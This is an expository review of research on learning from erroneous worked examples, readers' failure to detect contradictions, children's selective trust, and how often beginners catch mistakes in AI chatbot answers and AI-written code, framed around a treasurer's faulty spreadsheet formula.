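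A learner who doesn't know the rule could put the answer back into the original equation. With x = 1.5 the bracket equals 2.5, so the left side comes to 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 7. For this check to work, the learner must know that a solution makes the first line true, and must add up the bracket before multiplying. A learner who believes that 2(x + 1) equals 2x + 1 may use that rule in the check as well, get 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and accept the wrong answer.

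Beginners may also find the wrong step more natural than the right one. Zhao and Acosta-Tello describe pupils who solve 3x – 4 = 5 by subtracting 4 from both sides and get 3x = 1. Subtracting 4 would have been right for 3x + 4 = 5. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, note that misconceptions sometimes arise this way, when learners apply a rule beyond the cases it fits.

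Even people who know that an answer is wrong may not find the bad step. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, gave three flawed arguments to 16 pupils at a selective high school in Shanghai, eight with high mathematical ability and eight with average ability. One argument was a false proof that 5 is greater than 16. It multiplies two true inequalities, lg(1/4) > lg(1/5) and 2 > 1, where lg is the base-10 logarithm, to get 2 lg(1/4) > lg(1/5). That is the same as lg(1/16) > lg(1/5), which would make 1/16 greater than 1/5 and therefore 5 greater than 16. The multiplication is invalid because both logarithms in the first inequality are negative.

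The conclusion is plainly absurd, yet only two of the eight average pupils found the faulty step, while all eight strong pupils did. In each of the other two tasks, the pupils had to judge whether a solution was right, and five of the eight average pupils recognised that it was wrong. The sample is tiny, and six of the strong pupils had won prizes in a national competition. But the average pupils had a solid grounding in mathematics, and their tasks were about finding errors. The treasurer learned about as much from his bank statement as these pupils did from the absurd conclusion, and he knew far less about formulas than they knew about mathematics.

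### Große and Renkl's experiment on probability

Große and Renkl (2007) tested whether students learn more from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions than from correct solutions alone. The students learned probability by explaining worked solutions, and the researchers highlighted the errors for some students but not for others.

The effect of erroneous examples depended on what students already knew. According to Chen and colleagues, these examples helped advanced students with far transfer, or applying a principle to problems unlike the ones they studied. Beginners did significantly better when the researchers highlighted the errors, but highlighting did not help advanced students. Zhao and Acosta-Tello add that students with little prior knowledge learned more from correct examples.

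The ball problem suggests why. Suppose step 2 had given the chance of a white ball as 2/5 instead of 2/4. The fraction looks reasonable because the box started with five balls, two of them white. The final answer would be 6/25, or 0.24, which is too close to the correct 0.30 to look wrong from its size alone. An advanced student might stop at the 5, remember that the first ball is still out of the box, and understand better why the number drops to 4. A beginner would probably read on. If someone highlighted the 5, the beginner could work out the reason from the wording of the problem, though the advanced student would have found it without that help.

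Looking for an error is a kind of problem solving. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* places erroneous examples between complete solutions and unaided problems in how much help they give, because students have to find and fix the error themselves. If unaided problems overload beginners, searching for an unmarked error may too. Highlighting the error removes most of the search, which would explain why it helped beginners and made no difference to advanced students.

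### Experiments in which beginners gained

Later experiments with schoolchildren suggest that beginners can learn from errors too. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-graders to study the size of decimals by comparing either a correct example with an incorrect one or two correct examples. Children often think 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Pupils who compared correct with incorrect examples were better at learning correct procedures and remembering key concepts.

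Wesenberg and colleagues list Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's 2012 study of the same question among those that found no sign that the benefit depended on prior knowledge. A correct example alongside the wrong one may help make up for missing knowledge, because a child who could not reject the wrong answer when shown it alone can see that the two differ and look for the reason. However, Barbieri and Silla caution that other research has found such comparisons difficult for children who know little.

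Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that pupils with little prior knowledge benefited most from incorrect examples, which seems the opposite of Große and Renkl's result. They worked with five algebra classes at an American middle school. Over two to seven weeks, 46 pupils received four worksheets, each with four wrong solutions by invented students and four problems to solve. These worksheets highlighted the key mistakes and prompted pupils to consider what the invented student should have done. A comparison group of 47 pupils solved eight problems per worksheet and saw no examples.

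These pupils therefore did not have to find the errors. Barbieri and Booth suggested that the examples helped the weaker pupils by drawing attention to common mistakes that are easy to miss. If so, their result agrees with Große and Renkl's finding that beginners do better when someone highlights the error.

The evidence that the worksheets worked at all is weak. The What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026) gives two average test scores for the group with incorrect examples, 48.30 and 55.27, against 50.34 for the comparison group. Neither difference is statistically significant. The benefit for weaker pupils is therefore a subgroup result from an experiment with no clear overall effect, and such results often fail to replicate.

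A larger experiment by the same researchers gives it some support. Barbieri and Booth (2020) assigned 206 algebra pupils to four groups. One group explained correct solutions, a second explained errors in incorrect solutions, a third studied correct solutions while considering a mistake somebody might make, and the fourth only solved problems. All three groups with examples improved their knowledge of algebraic features more than the problem-solving group did. Only the group that saw actual errors also did better than the problem-solving group at solving equations.

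Barbieri and Silla later examined the pupils' written work to find out why. Pupils who studied any kind of example made fewer of the targeted mistakes in their practice problems, and this statistically accounted for their better grasp of concepts. Pupils who explained the errors shown in examples wrote more about the principles behind the procedures, which helped to account for why they solved equations better than the other example groups. However, the researchers did not assign pupils to write better explanations, so more able or motivated pupils may have both explained more and scored higher.

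Zhao and Acosta-Tello tested 90 ten-year-olds in Dalian, China, none of whom could solve the equation in a preliminary test. Teachers had rated half of them high in prior mathematical knowledge and half low. Two groups studied a correct example and an incorrect one for ten minutes, with a cross beside the wrong step and either the correct line or an explanation. The third group studied two correct examples with an explanation. All pupils then solved five equations, for a maximum of 15 points.

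| Pupils' prior knowledge | Error crossed out and corrected | Error crossed out and explained | Two correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12.60 | 11.93 | 10.67 |
| Low | 4.40 | 4.00 | 2.93 |

Zhao and Acosta-Tello conclude that the incorrect examples benefited stronger pupils more, but their figures do not support this. Stronger pupils who saw an error crossed out and corrected averaged 1.93 points more than those who saw two correct examples. For weaker pupils, the difference was 1.47 points. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the benefit depended on prior knowledge. The stronger pupils scored much higher in every group, and the weaker pupils' best group average was still under a third of the available points.

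The cross prompted one pupil to ask a question that the pupil might never have asked otherwise. After reading the correct example, the pupil noticed the cross beside a step in the other one and thought, "why was it wrong?" The pupil then went back to the correct example and saw that the multiplication applied to both terms.

### Explanations, feedback and kinds of error

A learner can know where an error is without knowing what is wrong with it. In *Fostering diagnostic knowledge through computer-supported, case-based worked examples*, Kopp, Stark and Fischer (2008) gave 153 medical students worked examples of diagnosis, with or without errors, and feedback that was either detailed or limited to the correct result. The students learned most about diagnosis when they had both errors and detailed feedback.

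The effect did not depend on how much the students already knew or how long they spent. This suggests good feedback can partly replace the knowledge a learner otherwise needs to understand an error. But even a beginning medical student knows more about medicine than the treasurer knows about formulas, so the result may not apply to people who know almost nothing about the task.

Wang and colleagues tested whether students can learn to explain errors better. They gave 91 medical students in China incorrect solutions to statistics problems, told them the solutions were wrong, and asked them to explain the mistakes. For about half of the students, an instructor first demonstrated how to do this with a simple erroneous example. These students averaged 78.02 on the mid-term exam, compared with 74.25 for the others. On the final exam, taken after the exercises had stopped, the averages were 77.49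 and 72.52. Because all the students studied erroneous examples, the experiment shows that guidance in explaining errors helps, but not whether errors teach better than correct solutions.

The average benefit of erroneous examples is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. The effect was g = 0.136, which would put the average student with erroneous examples ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. Erroneous examples helped more when students were given an explanation of the error or asked to explain it themselves.

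This finding on prompts seems to contradict Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, who found that prompts reduced the benefit of worked examples. But the two analyses cover different material. The average in Barbieri and colleagues' analysis includes many correct examples, and a beginner who copies a correct method without explaining it still has a correct method. A beginner who looks at a wrong method without working out why it is wrong has gained little, and may have learned the wrong method. Neither analysis tested this explanation directly. Barbieri and colleagues also found larger effects for correct examples alone than for incorrect examples, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. So a teacher with time for only one kind of example would do better to choose correct ones.

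Some errors are also harder to find than others. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students examples of code with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules for writing code. Code with a semantic error looks well formed but does the wrong thing. The novices found and corrected syntactic errors fairly accurately and learned more as a result. They rarely detected the semantic errors, which had no measurable effect on their learning.

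The assistant's error in the treasurer's formula is semantic. If the assistant had misspelt `SUMIF`, the spreadsheet would have shown an error message instead of a total, but the formula is valid and would be correct for a shorter list. Beginners are therefore most likely to learn from errors that software would probably have caught anyway, and to miss the kind that caused the missing £250.

The semantic errors did not measurably reduce what Beege and colleagues' students learned, which is mildly reassuring. But an overall learning score might not show whether a student had picked up one particular wrong idea. Students who missed an error may never have recognised it, or may have gone on to repeat it.

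### Why some beginners gain and others do not

The table sets the main experiments beside one another, with the help that each gave learners in finding or understanding the errors.

| Study | Learners | Help with the error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Große and Renkl (2007) | Students of probability | Highlighting, for some | Errors helped advanced students; beginners did better with highlighting than without |
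| Durkin | 74 pupils in grades four and five | A correct example for comparison | Comparing right with wrong helped |
| Barbieri and Booth (2016) | Mostly eighth-graders | Highlighting and prompts | Pupils with little prior knowledge gained most |
| Zhao and Acosta-Tello | 90 ten-year-olds | A cross, with a correction or explanation | Stronger and weaker pupils both gained |
| Kopp and colleagues | 153 medical students | Detailed feedback, for some | Errors helped mainly with detailed feedback |
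| Beege and colleagues | 128 novice programmers | Some errors were easier to spot | Syntactic errors helped; semantic errors made no difference |

Learners benefit from an error when they find out which step is wrong and why. People with enough knowledge can do this alone, but beginners need a mark that locates the error, an explanation, a correct example for comparison, or an error obvious enough to spot. Beginners had at least one of these in the experiments where they gained, so the results disagree less than a simple contrast between novices and experts would suggest.

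This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it in one experiment that varied all of these factors together. The studies also differ in subject, length and the learners' age, any of which could matter. Vorobeva, Douglas and Muldner, in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, found no benefit when undergraduates used a computer tutor on fractions, even though the students had to correct the errors. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university teaching guide that summarises Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer's 2025 review of 40 studies, lists task complexity as a further influence on the benefits.

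"Novice" also means different things in different experiments. Zhao and Acosta-Tello's stronger pupils were good at mathematics but new to equations. Chen and colleagues studied 26 students on a database course and called those who scored below the middle of the group novices. These novices had already had lectures and a lab session, and got about 82% on the preliminary questions about procedures. After studying erroneous examples, six of them raised their average score for correcting faulty code from 39% to 88%, while six who studied only correct examples went from 42% to 57%. The difference is large, but it comes from only 12 students, all of them advanced compared with the treasurer.

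Wesenberg and colleagues also point out that some researchers divide a class into a stronger half and a weaker half, which throws away information and can hide a real effect of prior knowledge, especially when the pupils all know similar amounts. Studies that found no difference between the halves are therefore weak evidence that prior knowledge doesn't matter.

### When nobody marks the error

Most of these researchers told learners that something was wrong. Zhao and Acosta-Tello put a cross beside the incorrect line. Wang and colleagues told students that the solution was incorrect. Tsovaltzi (2009), in *Erroneous Examples*, showed German sixth-graders a calculation by an invented girl called Susanne, with the instruction "Find the error in Susanne's calculation." These pupils still had to find the faulty step, but they knew there was one and that the task was not finished until they found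 it.

An assistant doesn't mark its errors, so the treasurer had no sign of which part of his formula to check. He was worse off than the beginners to whom Große and Renkl gave no highlighting, because those students were in a lesson about worked solutions and had reason to study each step, while he only wanted a total. He also had no teacher to explain the error and no correct formula to compare with the wrong one.

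Teachers have long worried that pupils who see wrong solutions will learn them. Zhao and Acosta-Tello call this fear unfounded, at least for learners with good prior knowledge, because pupils in their experiment did better with incorrect examples. Wang and colleagues argue more cautiously that errors need not reinforce misconceptions, "especially when the teaching materials identify the errors". Neither experiment shows that unmarked errors are safe. Pupils learn to avoid a step like 3 + 2x + 1 = 7 when it has a cross beside it, but may learn to copy it when it doesn't.

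An internalised error is a wrong step that a learner accepts and goes on to use. A researcher could measure how often this happens by giving beginners an example with an error that nobody points out, and later setting a new problem on which the wrong step gives a different answer from the right one. The experiments here tested whether errors can help people learn, so they do not show how often learners internalise them. Studies of contradictions that readers overlook in texts, and of errors that researchers plant in chatbots' answers, are closer to the treasurer's situation.

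Practice with marked errors may still prepare people for unmarked ones. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had middle-school pupils either correct and explain errors in decimal problems or solve the problems themselves. The pupils who had worked with errors did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether answers were correct. People need that skill when nobody has marked the error, but the pupils learned it in lessons on decimals, and it might not carry over to spreadsheets.

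### Whom the learners blamed

None of these studies measured whom learners blamed for an error, but some measured related feelings and beliefs. In Barbieri and Booth's 2016 experiment, pupils rated their own competence in algebra. The What Works Clearinghouse again gives two averages for pupils who had studied incorrect examples, 5.19 and 5.45, compared with 5.48 for those who had only solved problems. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that studying other people's mistakes made pupils feel less able. Doherty (2015) asked 207 algebra pupils how useful they thought errors were and whether they felt they belonged in mathematics. Those questions are closer to measuring pupils' attitudes to mistakes than their judgements of who made them.

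Working with errors can be unpleasant even when it helps. *Learning Math from Errors*, the Learning Scientists' summary of the experiment by Adams and colleagues, reports that pupils who worked with erroneous examples liked the lesson less than those who solved problems, but judged their own test performance more accurately. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, also linked erroneous examples to more confusion and frustration alongside better learning. A frustrated learner might blame themselves, the exercise or its author, and measures of frustration don't show which.

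The materials in these experiments also give learners little reason to think that an error is their own. They usually present the wrong solution as the work of an invented pupil, and the learner has to find or explain the mistake. A child who cannot find Susanne's error may feel slow, but still knows that Susanne made it. The treasurer could not be sure whose error he was looking at.

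## Why learners miss faults in instructions and texts

Nobody had told the treasurer that the formula he was reading was wrong. Psychologists have studied similar situations since the 1970s by planting faults in stories, textbook passages and game rules. They call the skill of catching such faults comprehension monitoring, which means keeping track of whether you understand and acting when you don't.

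To catch a contradiction, a reader has to hold two statements in mind together, see that they conflict, and decide that the text is wrong. The treasurer's formula stops at row 50, but his list runs to row 64. He can see the list, but he doesn't know that "B50" in the formula marks the last row, so he can't compare the two. Other readers do see a conflict but assume that they have misunderstood.

### Children and faulty instructions

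Markman (1977) gave young schoolchildren incomplete instructions for a game and a magic trick. The youngest often realised that something was missing only when they tried to follow the instructions. Trying to play a game can expose a missing rule because the game cannot continue without it. The treasurer followed his instructions too, but his formula still returned a total even though its range was too short.

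Contradictions can be harder to spot than gaps, because the reader may have to work out what a statement implies. In one passage from this research, fish live at the bottom of the ocean, where there is no light, and find their food by its colour. A child notices the conflict only by reasoning that nobody can see colours in the dark. Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, had some children repeat the inconsistent sentences, so that both were fresh in their minds, and warned some that there was a problem. Markman concluded that children aged roughly 8 to 12 can store the statements, draw the inference and make the comparison, but don't do so unprompted.

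Learners can fail to mention even very odd sentences. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, asked 20 sixth-graders to act as consultants on stories that other pupils had supposedly written. One story, a ten-sentence description of a circus, included the sentence "My mother's best dish fell off the dinner table and broke" near the end. The researchers asked up to ten questions after each story, from "Any comments?" to "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" Only five of the nine good readers and two of the eleven weaker ones mentioned the odd sentence in all four stories.

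A child who doesn't mention a fault may still have noticed it. Winograd and Johnston list a dozen other reasons for silence. For example, a reader may not believe that texts contain errors, or may expect a later sentence to clear things up. They also suggest that children may hesitate to call a story unintelligible because this could reflect badly on their own reading.

Reading times support the distinction between noticing and reporting. In *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, Zabrucky and Ratner (1986) had third- and sixth-graders read stories one sentence at a time. Both groups read the inconsistent sentences more slowly, but the sixth-graders were more likely to look back at them and to report them afterwards. The younger children evidently had some difficulty with these sentences, although slower reading doesn't show that they knew the cause.

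### The illusion of knowing

Adults miss contradictions too, and often feel sure that they have understood. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) began by testing readers with a long introduction to a topic in visual perception. A late passage contradicted an implication of the earlier ones. In two preliminary studies, 92% and 95% of readers were confident that they understood the contradictory passage. None of the readers interviewed in the second study had noticed the contradiction.

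The main experiment made the task much easier. Glenberg and colleagues put the two contradictory sentences next to each other at the end of a short text, told 94 psychology students to search for contradictions, and took them through a practice example. Each student then read three texts, one of which had no contradiction, and rated their understanding of each from 1 to 4.

One text was about politics, and its second-to-last sentence mentioned opinion polls that showed "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference". In one version, the last sentence explained "this stability", as though the reader already knew about it. In another, the last sentence made a short argument that ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presented the stability as new information. The researchers also varied the length. Half of the students read one paragraph, and the other half read two introductory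 paragraphs first.

| Length of text | How the contradiction appeared | Students who missed it | Students who missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As something already mentioned | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | As new information | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | As something already mentioned | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
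| Three paragraphs | As new information | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues think that a phrase like "this stability" sends readers back through the text to look for the stability, and there they find fluctuations instead. When a text presents something as new, readers have no reason to look back, so they just add it to what they know. Longer texts make this worse by giving readers more ideas to connect it to. The assistant also presented the treasurer's formula as new information. If it had written "since your list ends at row 50", he might have looked at the list and seen that it didn't end there.

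Feeling that one has understood turned out to be a poor guide. Across all four conditions, students rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases in which they found the contradiction, and in 68% of the cases in which they missed it. (Some of those who found it may have rated themselves highly because they had found it.)

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text, without actively checking, until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption takes almost no effort and is usually right. The researchers suspect that it is least reliable for unfamiliar subjects, where "our ability to detect ignorance is most impoverished", but they did not compare beginners with experts.

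The default assumption suits the treasurer's case well, since nothing about £930 interrupted him until he compared it with his bank statement.

### Explaining a contradiction away

Some readers who miss a contradiction have resolved it without realizing. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs with contradictory statements and later asked them to recall what they had read. Many had missed the contradiction, and these readers often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or added an explanation that reconciled them.

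Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern in a model of how people read. In the model, readers who miss a contradiction understand text normally but have too much confidence in their overall interpretation or their prior beliefs. They then drop or reinterpret a sentence that doesn't fit. The simulation shows that excessive confidence could produce these failures, but other causes might too.

Teenagers often miss contradictions in what they read. Sanjosé, Fernández and Vidal-Abarca (2010), in *Importancia de las destrezas de procesamiento de la información en la comprensión*, used a test developed by Otero and two co-workers. It has six short texts, and in four of them the last sentence directly contradicts the second. Among 52 Spanish students aged 15 and 16, 59.6% found none of the contradictions. In another group of 30, half found none.

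University students repair faulty texts too. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) describes an earlier study by Baker in which college students read six passages that each contained something confusing, such as an inconsistent fact. Even after Baker told them that the passages had faults and let them reread, they identified only 38% of the faults. Many had inferred something that made sense of the passage, given it a different meaning, or judged the problem too small to bother with.

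This is often a sensible way to read, since writers leave things out and expect readers to fill them in. Winograd and Johnston gave pupils a story set in a church, with a sentence about a teacher that was meant to be out of place. Some pupils assumed that the teacher was at Sunday school. But a repair like this can hide a real error. The treasurer could have decided that the missing £250 was for kit bought on a trip, and both his figures would have seemed right.

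### Does a warning help?

Baker and Anderson tested whether a warning makes readers more alert. They gave 90 undergraduates history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen. In one passage, students read that all industries were privately owned and, in the next sentence, that the government owned the textile industry. Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with others. When later asked which sentence, if any, was inconsistent, they answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, but only a quarter of them were right about all three passages.

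Half of the students knew from the start that some passages contained inconsistencies, but they read no more slowly than the others and noticed no more of the inconsistencies. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions, so a warning might help people more when they are skimming. In Markman's 1977 study and Baker's earlier one, children and adults caught more faults when researchers explicitly told them to find the problem.

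Warnings can also lead readers to see faults that aren't there. In a follow-up with 36 students at another university, who knew that some of the paragraphs had a fault, only 29% correctly said that a sound paragraph had none. Many complained that a passage conflicted with something they believed, for example that the society it described had no serfs. A novice who is told that the formula may be wrong could likewise change a part that was right.

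### Who is at fault when a message is unclear

Most of this research tests whether readers notice a fault, but Robinson and Robinson (1977) asked children who was to blame when an ambiguous message led to a mistake. For example, a speaker might ask for "the red triangle" when there are two, one big and one small, and the listener might pick the wrong one. An adult would say that the speaker should have been clearer. Young children tended to blame the listener rather than the speaker.

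These children may blame the listener because they think the message was fine, rather than because they side with the speaker. *Can children resist making interpretations when uncertain?* (Beck, Robinson and Freeth, 2007) reviews later work that supports this reading. Until about the age of seven, children tend to call ambiguous messages "good" or "clear" and claim that the speaker "said enough". In one kind of experiment, a child sees pictures of a strawberry and a tomato, and then a card covers one of them except for a small patch of red. Young children insist that they know which picture it is, even when they have been wrong before.

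Researchers disagree about why. Asher (1978), in *Referential Communication*, suggests young listeners look for something that fits the message and stop at the first match. A child who stops at the big red triangle never finds out that the small one fits too. If so, the order of the objects should matter more to younger children, and an experiment by Dickson found that it did. Others think children of this age don't yet understand that two people can take the same words differently.

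Neither account easily explains why young children hesitate. According to Beck and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds given ambiguous instructions for building a model paused and looked puzzled, yet tended to say they knew what to do. They seem to have noticed a difficulty without concluding that the instructions were at fault.

Children may also keep quiet out of politeness. Asher cites a study in which kindergarten children questioned only a quarter of the ambiguous messages they heard. In another, by Cosgrove and Patterson, an adult told some children they could ask questions if they weren't sure. This greatly increased the number of questions at every age except preschool. The older children could evidently tell when a message was unclear, but needed permission to say so.

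### How far adult novices resemble these children

The treasurer is hard to compare with the children who blamed the listener, because he was both speaker and listener: he wrote a request and then read a formula. When he says "I asked badly", he is blaming the speaker for an unclear message, as an adult would. He would be closer to the young children if he thought the formula was fine and decided that he must have pasted it into the wrong cell. He blames himself in both cases, but only in the second does he overlook a fault in a message he received.

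Young children judge an unclear message to be adequate, whereas the novice rightly suspects his own message. His mistake is not considering that the assistant's message might be faulty too.

Adults know that messages can be faulty. Glenberg and colleagues' students knew that there were contradictions and still missed up to 62% of them, so knowing that AI assistants make mistakes gives a novice only limited help. The treasurer doesn't know enough to show that this particular formula is wrong. A child who hears "the red triangle" with both triangles in view can find the fault by looking at the second one, but the treasurer can't read the formula, so having all of it in view doesn't reveal the error.

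Research on children supports the idea that knowing a subject helps people notice faults. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* compared statements that conflict with a known fact and statements that conflict with each other. Children more easily caught falsehoods about familiar things, but the difference between the two types disappeared once the researchers controlled for familiarity. Familiarity with the subject seems to have mattered more than the type of inconsistency.

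People can miss an error even when they know enough to detect it. In *Text validation*, adults who had to judge whether sentences were consistent with a text overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They had taken in the information they needed but had not used it when judging the sentences. An accountant in a hurry could therefore miss the "50" as well. Asking the accountant "Which rows does this add up?" would reveal the error at once, but the same question would not help the treasurer.

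A person's purpose also affects what they question. Morgado and colleagues (2014) gave secondary-school students short scientific texts and invited them to ask questions. Those reading to understand the text raised more problems with its explanations than those reading to carry out the experiment it described. People usually ask an assistant for a formula because they want to use it, so, on this evidence, they are less likely to ask why it works.

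A second opinion can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. PsyPost's *Children's ability to detect ambiguity in disagreements sharpens* reports experiments in which children heard two adults discuss what a child had meant, without hearing the original remark. Between the ages of 7 and 11, children got better at inferring from a disagreement that the remark had been ambiguous. The treasurer could use the same clue without understanding formulas. If he showed his request to two friends and one asked how many rows there were, he would know what he had left out, but not whether the assistant had guessed the number wrongly.

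### Trusting an informant who has been wrong

Young children are better at judging people than at judging messages. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) had children watch two people, one who had named things correctly and one who had not. Usually in this game, one person calls a ball a "ball" and the other calls it a "shoe", and then they give different names for an object the child has never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the person who had been right, a habit psychologists call selective trust.

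Three-year-olds did not reliably do this, although they did prefer someone who knew the names of things to someone who admitted not knowing. *Preschoolers monitor the relative accuracy of informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) reports Koenig and Harris's suggestion that children this age have trouble understanding that a person can hold a false belief. If so, they would find it easier to discount an informant who says "I don't know" than one who is confidently wrong.

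A speaker's record of errors can matter more to children than the speaker's status. In an experiment by Jaswal and Neely, which Corriveau and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds at first trusted an adult more than a child, but switched when the adult proved inaccurate and the child did not. So the young children in the Robinsons' research probably blamed the listener because they did not see an ambiguous message as wrong, rather than because they trusted speakers unconditionally.

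These experiments work because every child knows what a ball is. A novice has no comparable knowledge for checking an assistant's formulas. The treasurer can judge its answers about subjects he knows, such as the rules of his sport, but their accuracy may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its spreadsheets.

Children can also take account of why somebody was wrong. In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), 67 children aged three to six played a game with a puppet, trying to work out which of two toys was hidden in a tunnel. For some children, the puppet made three mistakes because it had the wrong kind of information. For example, it had felt the toy when the two toys differed only in colour. For the others, it made the same mistakes despite having the right information. The puppet then twice got the right information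 and contradicted the child's guess. Of the 35 children who had seen it make mistakes because it was poorly informed, 71% believed it both times, compared with 34% of the 32 who had seen it make mistakes when it was well informed.

Children do not always excuse errors that have a good explanation. In an earlier study by Nurmsoo and Robinson, a blindfolded speaker misnamed familiar objects. Children understood why the speaker had been wrong, but they still preferred the names given by someone who had made no mistakes, even after the blindfold came off. The researchers suggest that children may be stricter about knowledge they will use again, such as the name of an object, than about where one toy is hidden.

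Nobody had told the treasurer's assistant how long the list was, so it has the same kind of excuse as the puppet. If the treasurer knew that, he could reasonably give it the number of rows and trust its next formula a little more. But the children had seen whether the puppet looked or only felt. The treasurer doesn't know that the number of rows was the problem, so he can't tell whether the assistant lacked information or is bad at formulas.

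## How often beginners catch an AI assistant's errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most of the beginners they tested struggled to notice when a chatbot was wrong, even though they could ask it to explain its answers and could look the subject up elsewhere.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), published by the university where Li works, describes a study in which researchers built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to get specific facts wrong. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an online course. They could use the chatbot as much or as little as they wanted, and they also had an online textbook and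 search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

On average, participants had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The errors seem to have at least halved the number of problems learners got right.

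The 15% may understate how many errors people noticed. A learner who doubted a reply, found the right answer in the textbook and ignored the button would count as having missed the error. But if many people had done this, the practice scores would have been higher. The study was also a quasi-experiment in which the researchers did not fully randomise who met the errors, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those differences would have to be large to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

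Most people who use an assistant have less help than this. The treasurer, for example, had no textbook open beside his formula, and nobody had offered to pay him for finding a mistake.

### Checking only when an answer looks wrong

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Otherwise, Li explains, "they felt there was no need to check." This works well for people who know the subject, because they spend their effort on the replies most likely to be wrong.

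A beginner might not notice the error if a chatbot said the median of 3, 9, 4, 8 and 6 is 4 because 4 is in the middle of the list. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, so the correct answer is 6.

| What the learner already believes | Does the chatbot's answer conflict with it? | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers must be in order first | Yes | Checks, and finds the error |
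| Nothing about medians | No | Accepts 4 |
| The median is the middle of the list as written | No, it agrees | Accepts 4 with more confidence |

The learner with the misconception is in the worst position. If the chatbot had correctly answered 6, this learner would have seen a conflict and checked a right answer. Since people don't know which of their beliefs are misconceptions, they can't tell when the strategy will fail.

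Other participants accepted answers without checking because they felt the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported errors more often. Low trust may have made them more careful, but catching errors may also have lowered their trust.

A fluent style may also make errors harder to notice. In an experiment on car recommendations, Pan and Pawlik (*Towards the Dark Side of AI Adoption*, 2023) compared a chatbot that generates its replies with an older type that retrieves stored ones. People were less likely to notice the generative chatbot's errors and thought it more competent.

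Beginners outside the laboratory seem to check answers much as Li's participants did. Zhou (2026), in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, interviewed 21 Chinese students aged 15 to 18 who had used generative AI in their science lessons or homework for at least three months. They said they compared its answers with what they already knew, and some also consulted outside sources. Interviews can't show how many errors the students missed.

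### What code should do and what it does

A beginner who can follow code line by line can check it by working out what it will do. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had finished one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of what a program should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code that an AI model had written for the same problem and predicted what that code would actually output. Half of the tasks used faulty code.

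Students passed a part of a task only if they got all three outputs right. They passed 59.3% of the parts based on descriptions and 32.5% of those based on code, and did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

One problem called for a program that reverses the letters of each word in a list and then sorts the results alphabetically. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the letters again after sorting, so it returned "dog" and "cat". A student who traces the code will predict that output, but one who relies on the description will predict "god" and "tac".

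Of the 32 students, 29 relied on the description at least once, giving the same output for the code as for the description even though the code did something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code worked as described. Zi and colleagues had reminded the students that the code might have bugs, but still suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces.

Some of these students may have given the intended output as their best guess because they couldn't follow the code, not because they trusted it. More than half of the students said the code used programming language features they didn't know, and one wrote of an expression that reverses text, "I did not know what word[::-1] did". A warning might help students who trust the code too much, but not those who, like the treasurer, can't read it.

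Half of the students came across code that seemed wrong to them but could not predict what it would do. One of them wrongly decided that the sample output supplied with the problem "was incorrect". Another student mistook a function that called itself, which is a standard technique, for a mistake and wrongly predicted an error for every input. Students can therefore miss a real fault in unfamiliar code or think that correct code is faulty.

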